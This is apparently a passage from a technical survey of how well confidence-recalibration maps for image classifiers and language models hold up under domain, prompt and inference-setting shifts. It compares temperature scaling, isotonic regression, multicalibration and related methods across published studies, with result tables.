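Another way to prepare a pooled map for unknown shifts is to corrupt the calibration data. In *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020) added random noise to the validation images at ten levels, chosen so that accuracy fell in even steps from its normal value to chance. They then fitted an ordinary map to all the copies together. The test distortions, such as rotation, fog and blur, did not occur in the calibration data.

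They tested four networks on CIFAR-10 and seven on ImageNet. Some of the average ECEs over all distortions and strengths were:

| Network and data | Uncorrected | One temperature | One temperature, perturbed data | Isotonic regression, perturbed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 32.3% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 4.9% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 13.0% | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.7% |
| VGG19, ImageNet | 5.7% | 4.5% | 9.3% | 2.9% |
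| MobileNetv2, ImageNet | 6.3% | 14.3% | 9.9% | 4.6% |
| Xception, ImageNet | 20.5% | 6.8% | 6.0% | 10.1% |

Tomani and colleagues write that fitting on perturbed data lowered the calibration error of every kind of map, but in their results it improved a single temperature for nine of the 11 networks. On ImageNet, fitting the temperature on perturbed data doubled VGG19's error, and MobileNetv2's uncorrected scores had lower error than its scores after scaling with a temperature fitted on either ordinary or perturbed data. Isotonic regression improved for all 11 networks, although the version fitted on ordinary data was a weak baseline on ImageNet, with errors between 12% and 18%. Isotonic regression fitted on perturbed data had lower error than a single temperature fitted on ordinary data for nine of the 11.

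The two maps also differ on undamaged images, where a single temperature fitted to the perturbed ImageNet data was about as badly calibrated as no correction, while isotonic regression stayed close to the best ordinary maps. Noise tends to lower a network's confidence as well as its accuracy, so the score carries some information about how damaged an image is. Isotonic regression can lower the other scores without changing the high ones, but a single temperature has to adjust them all together.

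The method needs no data from the target domain, but it does need a guess about how severe the shift will be, because the calibration map depends on how many badly damaged images the calibration set contains. It also improved the scores less than one would expect from the reductions in ECE. On ImageNet, fitting a single temperature on perturbed instead of unperturbed data changed the Brier score by at most 0.017 in either direction, from values of around 0.6 to 0.8. Most of that score is refinement loss, which better calibration cannot reduce.

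### Multi-domain temperature scaling

If labelled data from several domains are available, a map can learn from how those domains differ. Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, do this in three steps:

1. Fit a separate temperature $\hat T_k$ to the calibration data of each domain $k$.
2. Take the features $\Psi(x)$ from the network's last hidden layer, and find the weights $\theta$ that best predict each case's domain temperature by linear regression:

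$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\sum_k\sum_i\bigl(\Psi(x_{i,k})\cdot\theta-\hat T_k\bigr)^2.$$

3. For a new case, compute $\hat T(x)=\Psi(x)\cdot\hat\theta$ and divide the logits by it.

The method needs domain labels only for fitting. It sets a new image's temperature from the image's features, so the image needs no domain label and can come from a domain that was not in the calibration set.

Suppose regimes A and B of the earlier example are two domains, and one feature, $x$, is 0 in A and 1 in B. Their temperatures are 0.47 and 2.24, so the regression gives $\hat T=0.47+1.77x$. A case at $x=0.5$ gets a temperature of 1.36, which turns a score of 0.80 into 0.74. A case at $x=-0.3$ would get a negative temperature, so this map, like the other smooth ones, is safer if its temperatures stay within the fitted range.

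Yu and colleagues tested the method on microscope images of cells, where each laboratory experiment is a domain (four known and 14 new), and on photographs of landmarks (30 known and 14 new). They also used 200 classes of ImageNet with 15 kinds of distortion at five severities. Each kind and severity is a domain there, and the undistorted images are another. In the main test the known domains had severities 1 and 5 and the new ones had severities 2 to 4. A harder test kept severity 5 for the end. The table gives the average ECE over the new domains:

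| Images and network | Uncorrected | One temperature | Multi-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells, ResNet-50 | 26.22% | 13.78% | 5.25% |
| Cells, DenseNet-121 | 24.49% | 13.08% | 5.38% |
| Landmarks, ResNet-50 | 11.36% | 10.75% | 9.76% |
| ImageNet, severities 2–4, ResNet-50 | 6.87% | 5.70% | 4.55% |
| ImageNet, severities 2–4, vision transformer | 4.09% | 4.01% | 3.86% |
| ImageNet, severity 5, ResNet-50 | 11.45% | 7.97% | 5.89% |
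| ImageNet, severity 5, EfficientNet | 6.37% | 10.45% | 8.31% |
| ImageNet, severity 5, vision transformer | 7.02% | 7.33% | 6.16% |

More flexible regressions made little difference. On the cell images with ResNet-50, kernel regression reached 4.99% and nearest-neighbour regression reached 5.44%.

### Why the gains differ so much

The method removed more than 8 points of error on cell images but only 0.15 points for the vision transformer on distorted photographs. Much of the difference comes from the higher initial error on cell images.

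On the cell images, a single temperature left an average ECE of 9.83% in the known experiments but only 5.77% when Yu and colleagues pooled their data, because errors in different experiments partly cancelled. In the new experiments, the two figures were 13.78% and 13.51%. Almost nothing cancelled, so the single temperature was wrong in the same direction nearly everywhere. In a typical new experiment, average confidence differed from accuracy by 13.7 points with the single temperature and by 4.8 points with multi-domain scaling. Multi-domain scaling therefore corrected an overall drift that the single temperature had left uncorrected, as well as distinguishing new experiments from one another.

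The transformer's scores hardly needed correcting, since its ECE was 4.09% even without a calibration map. Some of that is noise, because Yu and colleagues sorted about 10,000 images per domain into 100 bins. If the scores were spread evenly over the bins, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 3%. Correction could therefore lower the ECE by at most a percentage point or two, and a good single temperature already gave a little of that reduction.

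Noise also inflates the measured ECE for landmarks. The smallest domains have about 300 photographs in 20 bins, so on the same assumption even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 8%. The reported drop from 10.75% to 9.76% may therefore be a sizeable part of the error that any method could remove. Pooling the new domains reduces the noise, and the pooled ECE fell from 7.10% to 6.14%.

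Similarity between new and old domains also matters. The method only has to interpolate for severities 2 to 4, which lie between the known severities, but it has to extrapolate to severity 5, where the remaining errors were larger for all four networks. Its advantage over a single temperature was also larger at severity 5, at 1.2 to 3.3 points compared with 0.2 to 2.2 at severities 2 to 4. A single temperature extrapolates even worse because it cannot adjust to the change in severity.

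For EfficientNet at severity 5, however, the uncorrected scores did better than those corrected by either map. Yu and colleagues suggest that training on altered images may have made the network more robust to severe distortion. Corrections learned on milder distortions then only made the scores worse.

They also prove a bound on the error in a new domain. The bound is the sum of the map's average error in the old domains, the distance between the new domain's inputs and the closest mixture of old ones, a term for sampling noise, and the smallest error any one map could achieve in both the mixture and the new domain. That last term can be large, and nobody can compute it without labels from the new domain. The bound shows why similarity helps, but it gives no way to tell in advance whether a given domain is similar enough.

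In several comparisons, the multi-domain method brought no improvement or made calibration worse. When ECE was computed over all the new domains together, the transformer did slightly worse with the method (2.09% against 1.91%). Three of the four networks also did slightly worse with it in the known ImageNet domains. Even on the measure more favourable to the method, a sizeable minority of domains did slightly worse than with a single temperature. The large improvements came in domains where a single temperature had left an ECE above 8%.

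The comparison with other pooled maps is mostly reassuring. On ImageNet at severities 2 to 4, isotonic regression reached 5.23% for ResNet-50 and 3.97% for the transformer, so the transformer's gain over isotonic regression was only 0.11 points. For cells and landmarks, the columns for these maps in the paper's table appear to be out of order, but even the lowest figure for any of them on cells with ResNet-50, 6.56%, is above 5.25%. The comparison does not include an ensemble or a pooled map fitted with textures or perturbed images.

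Roschewitz and colleagues left the method out of their benchmark because it requires several domains that reliably cover future shifts, which they call "a highly impractical assumption". That objection is fair for a model built from one hospital's scans, but a laboratory that repeats the same experiment, or a company with many customers, already has such domains.

### A temperature computed from the whole test set

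In *Domain-Adaptive and Subgroup-Specific Cascaded Temperature Regression for Out-of-Distribution Calibration*, Wang, Chen and Su (2024) apply many different transformations to the validation images and treat each transformed copy as a domain, instead of collecting several real domains.

The map works in two stages. It first sorts the cases of a data set by predicted class, divides each class into high, medium and low confidence, and computes the mean and variance of the class probabilities in every subgroup. A small network uses these statistics to produce one temperature for each predicted class. After that correction, a second network uses similar statistics for ten confidence levels to produce a temperature for each level. Training adjusts both networks to lower the ECE on the transformed copies.

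At prediction time, the method computes the summary from the target data, so it needs the whole unlabelled test set, or at least a large batch of it, and cannot correct the first case as it arrives. If a batch mixes two domains, the summary describes the mixture, and both domains get the same set of temperatures.

Unlike most studies of conditional maps, this one compared its method with pooled maps fitted to perturbed data, as in the work of Tomani and colleagues. For each kind of pooled map, the table shows the lowest ECE among five maps. This slightly overstates their performance, because nobody would know in advance which map to choose.

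| Training data and test set | Uncorrected | Best pooled, ordinary data | Best pooled, perturbed data | Cascaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, postal digits (USPS) | 22.60% | 25.47% | 9.55% | 4.54% |
| MNIST digits, house numbers (SVHN) | 11.92% | 14.47% | 0.83% | 4.96% |
| CIFAR-10, new photographs (CIFAR-10.1) | 6.11% | 1.37% | 4.16% | 1.52% |
| CIFAR-10, distorted new photographs | 37.61% | 25.44% | 16.72% | 6.28% |
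| CIFAR-10, a further collection (CIFAR-F) | 14.71% | 7.44% | 2.86% | 2.83% |
| TinyImageNet, distorted | 21.69% | 11.95% | 5.49% | 3.84% |

Much of the gain over ordinary maps came from perturbing the data. On distorted TinyImageNet, perturbation reduced the best pooled error from 11.95% to 5.49%, and the cascaded method reduced the error further to 3.84%. The cascaded method did clearly better on distorted CIFAR-10.1 and postal digits, equally well on CIFAR-F, and worse on house numbers. On the undistorted CIFAR-10.1 photographs, where the shift was mild, an ordinary pooled map did slightly better.

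The main advantage of Wang and colleagues' method may be that it did not fail badly on any target dataset. A single temperature fitted to perturbed data gave an ECE of 0.83% on house numbers but 8.54% on CIFAR-10.1, which was worse than the 6.11% of the uncorrected scores. A fixed map corrects for the same level of damage on every target, while the cascaded map can estimate that level from the unlabelled scores.

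Two points weaken the evidence. The paper trains the method on ECE and evaluates it mainly on ECE, without reporting the Brier score or log loss, which would show whether the predictions improved. It also gives two different figures for the full method on the same test sets without explaining why. For the distorted CIFAR-10.1 photographs, for example, one table gives 6.28% and another gives 3.24%, so differences of about one percentage point are weak evidence.

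### An old map on altered text

The experiments so far measure how well an old map performs, but some error would remain even after refitting. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (Khan and Misri, 2026) measures the error of both old and refitted maps for Laya, a text model that picks one of several options supplied by the user, such as a category for a support ticket.

They fitted histogram binning to the scores on clean text. They then altered the same texts in six ways, including typing errors and cutting each text in half, and compared the old map with one fitted to the altered texts. The worst alteration was putting everything in capitals, which reduced accuracy from 68% to 50%. Khan and Misri's error measure is the average ECE over groups of questions, defined by question type and number of options:

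| Scores on upper-case text | Laya | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.260 | 0.202 |
| Map fitted to clean text | 0.169 | 0.160 |
| Map fitted to upper-case text | 0.116 | 0.091 |
| Share of the possible gain from the old map | 63% | 38% |

The possible gain is the difference in error between no correction and a refitted map. For Laya it is $0.260-0.116=0.144$, and the clean-text map achieved 0.091 of that, or 63%. This share is not the same for every model. The fine-tuned model's uncorrected scores were already well calibrated on clean text, with an error of 0.056, so a map fitted there had little miscalibration to learn from. An old correction can help more after a shift when more of the miscalibration was present before it.

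The paper doesn't make clear whether the binning was separate for each group, so this test provides little evidence about conditional maps in particular. In a more direct test, Khan and Misri fitted a separate temperature for each of four groups, using 1,065 items from seven test sets. The average group error fell from 0.143 to 0.073 when they divided the items at random for fitting and testing, but only to 0.099 when they fitted the temperatures to six sets and tested on the seventh. The error rose on two of the held-out sets, from 0.058 to 0.092 on multilingual text and from 0.143 to 0.156 on questions about urgency.

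They repeated this on 33 versions of the model. Separate temperatures helped 31 of them when the data were split at random, but only 21 when a whole set was left out. Thirty of the versions came from similar training on the same data, so these are far from 33 independent tests. Still, the difference is a clear reason to be wary of random splits, which most studies of conditional maps rely on.

The pooled comparison is weak. A single temperature for all items raised the average group error to 0.210, because questions with 12 options needed much lower confidence and those with three to five options needed slightly higher confidence. Any method that separates the groups would look good against that baseline. Khan and Misri did not report isotonic regression or Platt scaling fitted to all the groups together. Language models also generated the texts and their labels, so accuracy means agreement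 with the labelling model. One of the four groups had only 25 items.

### Comparing the studies

The studies differ in the shift they test, in what the map needs and in how hard the pooled competition was:

| Study | Shift | Data for fitting | Data from the target | Strongest pooled rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roschewitz and colleagues | New scanners, places and image types | One labelled domain, unrelated images | None | One temperature fitted with textures |
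| Tomani and colleagues | Distortions, unusual views of objects | One labelled domain with added noise | None | The method is itself pooled |
| Yu and colleagues | New experiments, new landmark photographs, distortions | Several labelled domains | None | Isotonic regression on ordinary data |
| Wang and colleagues | Other image collections, distortions | One labelled domain with many alterations | A large unlabelled batch | Five maps fitted to perturbed data |
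| Khan and Misri | Altered text, a new test set | One labelled collection | None, or labels for refitting | One temperature |

The most convincing evidence for a conditional map comes from the experiment on cell images, where the shift was real, no data came from the target domain, and the gain was far too large to be noise. The conditions were favourable, though, because every domain was another run of the same kind of experiment and the uncorrected scores were very poor. The shifts in the benchmark of Roschewitz and colleagues were also real, but the calibration data came from a single source, and the maps that adjusted each case had no reliable advantage over a cautious temperature.

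These two results are compatible. A network's features can show that a new image is unusual, but measuring how accuracy changes on images that are unusual in that way requires labelled data from other domains. With labelled data from only one domain, calibration must rely on an assumed relation or one simulated with noise and textures.

No study has yet compared the strongest conditional and pooled maps in the same test. Yu and colleagues did not try textures, perturbed data or ensembles, and Roschewitz and colleagues did not try several domains. A useful experiment would fit both kinds of map on the same labelled domains, test them on domains left out entirely, and report log loss as well as ECE for each map. The 8-point gain on cell images was measured against ordinary pooled maps, and a better pooled map might reduce it.

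A few labels from the target may help more than either approach. In Khan and Misri's data, separate temperatures fitted to only ten labelled items per group, drawn from all seven sets, gave an average group error of 0.089, compared with 0.099 for temperatures fitted to every item in the six other sets. The difference is small and noisy, but 40 items were enough to match several hundred from the other sets.

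## Language models: topic, task and prompt as context

The same language model may answer a question about tax law and then one about football, and its users rarely have labelled answers for either. A recalibration map fitted on one task therefore often has to work on another. Language models also pose a difficulty that image classifiers do not, because users can obtain a confidence score in several ways, and each depends on the prompt.

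### Four kinds of confidence score

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Researchers derive confidence scores in four main ways:

- Token probability: the score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. For an answer of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, it is 0.6. Averaging keeps long answers from scoring low merely because they are long.
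- True-or-false probability: the model receives the question with a proposed answer and has to reply "True" or "False". The score is the probability of "True" divided by the sum of both. (SECL, which recalibrates a model during use, learns from a score of this kind.)
- Stated confidence: the model writes a number, such as 85%, next to its answer.
- Agreement: the model answers the same question many times, and the score is the share of these answers that match the one in question.

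Token and true-or-false probabilities require access to the model's internal figures, which providers of commercial models often withhold. Stated confidence and agreement work with any model. Stated confidence adds almost no computation, but agreement multiplies the computation needed for every answer.

Each of these scores is more reliable on some topics than on others. In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that is overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about US state capitals, yet calibrated overall.

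Commercial models vary in the same way. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 multiple-choice questions. They covered spatial reasoning, exact calculation, single words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on the spatial and word questions but slightly underconfident on the unknowable ones. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds.

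Flash-Lite may not need a conditional map, though. Its stated confidence was nearly always either about 25% or above 80%. If most of the low scores were for unknowable questions, a pooled map could raise the low scores and lower the high ones. The benchmark has only 50 questions of each kind, so a model's accuracy on one kind has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points.

### Groups made from prompts

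Prompts are not labeled by topic, so Detommaso and colleagues constructed groups in two ways. First, they used a text encoder to turn each prompt into a list of numbers and clustered the results. Second, they asked the language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it concerns mathematics or requires high-school knowledge. The groups based on these questions are easy to understand and can overlap, but each question requires another call to the model.

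They then corrected true-or-false scores with the find-and-repair algorithm for multicalibration. In its original form the algorithm overfits, because one group's cases in one narrow bin may be very few. They made three changes:

- Larger cells: an update covers all of a group's cases with scores above (or below) some value, not just those in one bin.
- A flexible correction: because such a cell contains many different scores, the update fits a two-parameter logistic curve to them instead of adding the same amount to each.
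- Early stopping: the algorithm stops when the Brier score on separate validation data no longer falls, or when the next cell is too small.

The table shows averages across four language models. The Brier scores cover six question-answering data sets, with clusters as the groups. The topic errors are average squared calibration errors within 16 subject areas of MMLU, a collection of exam questions, with the yes-or-no groups.

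| Correction | Brier score | Topic error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.337 | 0.091 |
| Platt scaling (pooled) | 0.215 | 0.027 |
| Histogram binning (pooled) | 0.215 | 0.032 |
| Logistic regression on score and groups | 0.213 | 0.027 |
| Original find-and-repair | 0.244 | 0.041 |
| Modified find-and-repair | 0.212 | 0.023 |

The changes clearly worked, since the original algorithm did worse than both pooled maps and the modified one did better. But Platt scaling alone achieved 98% of the improvement in Brier score and 94% of that in topic error. The paper calls its gains over existing methods substantial, which is a fair description of the gains over uncorrected scores but hardly of those over Platt scaling. Hansen and colleagues' advice to try a pooled map first seems to hold for text too.

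Grouping added nothing on one data set, MathQA. About 78% of the answers were wrong, and giving every answer a score of 22% would have produced a Brier score of 0.173. Every correction except the original find-and-repair had that same Brier score, so their scores hardly separated right answers from wrong ones.

All four models were open, and none had more than 13 billion parameters. The method's guarantee covers only prompts like those in the calibration set, so a new kind of task requires new labels and a new fit.

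### Groups made from the model's reasoning

Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) use this text as a second source of groups. They have another language model answer questions about each chain, such as whether it contains an expression of uncertainty, a retracted claim or a comparison of several plausible answers.

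Fedorova and colleagues' main illustration is a real case in which one score covered two regimes. A topic-based map assigned confidences between 70% and 80% to 87 test answers about computer security. Average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%, so the map looked well calibrated. In 34 of the 87 cases, the reasoning weighed several plausible answers, and only half of those answers were right. The other 53 answers were right 90.6% of the time. The researchers chose this example to make the point, so a 40-point gap is probably not typical.

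The full test used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on four sets of questions. These are the Brier scores on held-out answers:

| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Histogram binning (pooled) | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
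| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Adding reasoning groups to topic groups lowered the Brier score by between 4.5% and 15%. Using both kinds of group lowered it by between 18% and 26% compared with the pooled map, a much larger gain than Detommaso and colleagues found. The pooled map was only histogram binning, but binning did about as well as Platt scaling on their data, so a weak baseline probably doesn't explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that the reasoning contains information about correctness that neither the prompt nor the original score provides.

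In all six topics that the paper plots, answers with an initial score above 90% were right less often than the pooled map predicted if the reasoning expressed uncertainty, and more often if it didn't. This helps to explain why reasoning groups alone improved calibration within topics, even though the algorithm never received the topics.

More groups do not always help, as a small example in the paper shows. Three equally common kinds of answer, P, Q and R, have true probabilities of 1, 0 and 0.6 and scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. If the only group consists of P and Q, the algorithm corrects them to 1 and 0 and leaves R at 0.2, for an average squared error of 0.05. If a group containing all three is added, the largest violation is among the answers scored 0.2, so the algorithm raises P and R to 0.8, the score Q already has. With a loose tolerance, the algorithm stops there, with an average squared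 error of 0.24.

Fedorova and colleagues also tested their maps on question sets that they hadn't used for fitting. Each map did best on the set it was fitted to, but they report that the maps with reasoning groups transferred well. This is plausible because an expression of doubt may mean much the same in any subject. However, the result covers only one small model, and fitting a map still requires labelled answers from at least one similar task.

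### A temperature for a task without labels

*Thermometer* avoids the need for labels on the new task. Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, train a small network $\psi$ on several tasks that do have labels. It takes the language model's features $\phi(x)$ for a prompt $x$ and returns a temperature. For a new task with $N$ unlabelled prompts, the temperature is the average

$$\hat T=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\psi(\phi(x_n)).$$

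All questions in the task get the same temperature, so within a task the method is an ordinary pooled map.

Training minimises log loss over all the labelled tasks, with each task's logits divided by its average temperature. A mild penalty keeps the temperatures from approaching zero or growing very large. Unlike multi-domain temperature scaling, the method learns everything in one step and uses a nonlinear network. Shen and colleagues found that a nonlinear network worked better than a linear map, and that one temperature per task calibrated language models better than one per question.

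The learned relation carried over to similar new tasks without refitting. It also carried over between model sizes: a network trained on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2-Chat, an open model from 2023, improved calibration for the 70-billion-parameter version too. Averaging over more prompts makes the temperature more stable but not necessarily more correct. If features relate to overconfidence differently in the new task than in the training tasks, every prompt's estimate will be off in the same direction.

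Work from 2026 takes other approaches. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) addresses the same problem, that a temperature fitted to one data set generalises poorly to others. It learns temperatures together with the model's parameters during training, which requires the ability to train the model. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that a single fitted temperature beat more elaborate methods that adjust each token. Neither result shows that predicting a temperature from prompts is obsolete, but such a method has to beat a strong and very simple baseline.

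### The prompt changes the score

Confidence scores based on token probability can differ widely even for the same answer to the same question. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, collected answers from five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions. They kept each answer fixed and computed its token probability after different introductory texts. The table shows averages over the 20 combinations of model and question set. The last column shows AUROC, the chance that a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing.

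| Text before the answer | Average score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The question and "Answer:", as the user's message | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| The question, then "Answer:" at the start of the reply | 0.185 | 0.549 |
| A request for only a short guess, then "Answer:" | 0.562 | 0.722 |
| A request for a guess and its probability, then "Guess:" | 0.732 | 0.757 |

The scores were too low in 18 of the 20 combinations with the plain question, and too high in all 20 with the "Guess:" prompt. Most of the change came from asking for a short guess. After a plain question, a model might begin with a full sentence or an explanation, so the bare answer "Paris" probably gets a low probability even if the model would never name another city. Asking for a short guess rules out most of these longer responses, so the probability depends more on which answer is right.

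A map fitted under one prompt worked poorly under the other. When isotonic regression was fitted and tested under the same prompt, the Brier score was 0.196 for the plain question and 0.170 for the "Guess:" prompt. Swapping the two maps raised both scores to about 0.32, which is worse than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 50% would have given. Platt scaling did better in one direction, with a Brier score of 0.22 when the map for the plain question was applied to the "Guess:" prompt. But swapping made results worse in all 20 combinations with either kind of map.

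Refitting corrects the level of the scores but not their order. Since the AUROC differs between prompts, no increasing function can turn one prompt's scores into the other's, so the choice of prompt limits how good any pooled map can be.

The prompt affected the scores at least as much in four bigger open models, with up to 72 billion parameters, but the tests of old maps covered only the smaller models. The effect was much weaker for four of the five original models when they chose a letter from a list of options, presumably because that format already restricts the reply.

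Stated confidence has a similar weakness. Kim and Kang had the models rate two accepted spellings of the correct answer to trivia questions. Confidence was 11 points higher for the main spelling than for the first alternative, but only about 6 points higher for correct answers than for plausible wrong ones. A calibration map fitted to a model's own answers may therefore be unsuitable for checking answers from other sources.

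### Precision and sampling temperature

Operators can also change a model's scores without changing the prompt. They can quantize the model, which stores its parameters with fewer digits to save memory, or adjust the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the output is. The sampling temperature divides the logits, just as the temperature in a recalibration map does, so adjusting it changes the probabilities.

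Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested what this does to conformal prediction sets. They ran eight small open models, with up to about 7 billion parameters, under 12 settings that combined three levels of precision with four temperatures. The models were in use with 4-bit parameters and a temperature of 0.5, and the target was 90% coverage:

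| Questions | Threshold from the same setting | Average over the 11 other settings | Worst other setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia topics | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

The questions and the trained model were the same throughout. A change in temperature can cause such a drop. Suppose three options have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the set includes every option with a probability of at least 0.05. Halving the temperature changes the probabilities to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the set no longer includes the last option, even if it is the correct one.

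It is less clear how much quantization contributes. Of the 11 other settings, nine have a different temperature and only two differ in precision alone, so the averages mostly reflect temperature. Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that heavy quantization can make the problem worse, and that the size and even the direction of the effect vary between models and tasks.

An operator who records the settings can fix the problem by giving each setting its own threshold. If the settings are unknown, the operator can use the most cautious of these thresholds, which restored the target coverage in nearly every test but produced larger prediction sets. Pooling the calibration data from all 12 settings did not help much, and coverage on MMLU-Pro was only 68.6%.

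### Transfer between languages and tasks

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, make refitting easier by using agreement between two of the model's answers in place of correct answers. The model answers each calibration question twice, and the outcome is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. Isotonic regression then fits a map from the first answer's score to this outcome. If 100 answers have a score of 0.80 and the second answer matches in 60 cases, the map turns 0.80 into 0.60. A single match reveals little about one question, but the average over many questions shows how often answers with that score repeat. Once the map is fitted, the model needs to answer each new question only once.

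One version starts from token probabilities. Another trains a small model to predict agreement from the language model's internal state, and then calibrates that prediction. Zollo and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. When calibration and test questions came from the same set, the token-probability version lowered the average ECE from 0.197 to 0.069 without labels.

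They also applied maps from one set of questions to another. The table compares these with maps refitted on the target set:

| Questions and score | Raw token probability | Map from another set | Refitted map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, token probability | 0.101 | 0.140 | 0.045 |
| Mathematics, learned score | 0.101 | 0.095 | 0.046 |
| General questions, token probability | 0.290 | 0.180 | 0.094 |
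| General questions, learned score | 0.290 | 0.157 | 0.119 |

Between the two mathematics sets, the map for token probabilities left the scores worse than no correction, and the map for the learned score achieved only about a tenth of the possible gain. On general questions, the old maps achieved 56% and 78% of the possible gain. The maps worked better when the language of the mathematics problems changed, for example from Romance languages to others. The raw ECE of 0.135 fell to 0.081 with the token-probability map and to 0.076 with the learned-score map.

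Refitting needs only two answers to each of a few hundred unlabelled questions, so there is little reason to rely on an old map when such questions are available. As with SECL, the main risk of using agreement is that a model may repeat a wrong answer, which the refitted map will then treat as reliable.

A different approach is to train the model itself to state its confidence more accurately. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) has the model state its confidence twice, before it reasons and after it answers. Before reasoning, the model can only judge the question, so the training target is how often its sampled answers to that question are correct. Afterwards it can judge the answer it has just written, so the target is whether that answer is correct.

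They trained two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, on mathematics problems alone. They then tested the second confidence score on other subjects without any refitting. These are the ECEs before and after the training:

| Test questions | 7 billion, before | 7 billion, after | 30 billion, before | 30 billion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.208 | 0.028 | 0.137 | 0.022 |
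| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.419 | 0.093 | 0.248 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 0.276 | 0.082 | 0.298 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 0.720 | 0.296 | 0.887 | 0.399 |

Much of the improvement carried over to science and trivia. But both models remained far too confident on SimpleQA, where they were right only about 5% of the time. Assigning 5% confidence to every answer would have given a Brier score of about 0.05, compared with 0.163 for the smaller model and 0.214 for the larger.

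On GPQA, the smaller model had a low ECE, but its Brier score of 0.246 was slightly worse than the 0.236 it would get by using its average accuracy as the confidence for every answer. The larger model's Brier score was 0.205, better than the 0.244 it would get the same way.

Matching each target to its position seems to matter for transfer. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets, ECE rose on all three new subjects for both models, including from 0.111 to 0.256 for the larger model on TriviaQA.

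### Evidence from leading models

Most of these results concern open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and evidence on the strongest commercial models of 2026 is thin. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked several of them to state their confidence. In one condition, GPT-5.6-sol gave 123 answers a confidence of 90% or more. Its confidence in these answers averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% were right. In the condition the paper calls "buried", the figures were almost the same, at 98.4% and 81.4%, so a calibration map fitted in either condition would have worked in the other.

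Such a map would lower nearly every score to about 82%. This would correct the average but not help a user decide which answers to check. As in the two-regime example, choosing those answers would require additional information, such as the topic or signs of doubt in the reasoning. Claude Fable 5's scores were more spread out in the same audit, so a pooled map has more variation to use.

Confidence scores can also remain informative on very hard problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It estimated its chance of settling each one and then attempted 87 of them. The AUROC was 0.714, so if we pair a conjecture it settled with one it did not, the settled one had the higher estimate about 71%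 of the time.

These experiments measure the models' raw scores and do not compare pooled and conditional maps, so it is unknown whether a leading model would also gain from reasoning groups, as an 8-billion-parameter model did. Outside researchers could test this using stated confidence, topic groups and a modest set of labelled answers, without access to the model's internal probabilities.
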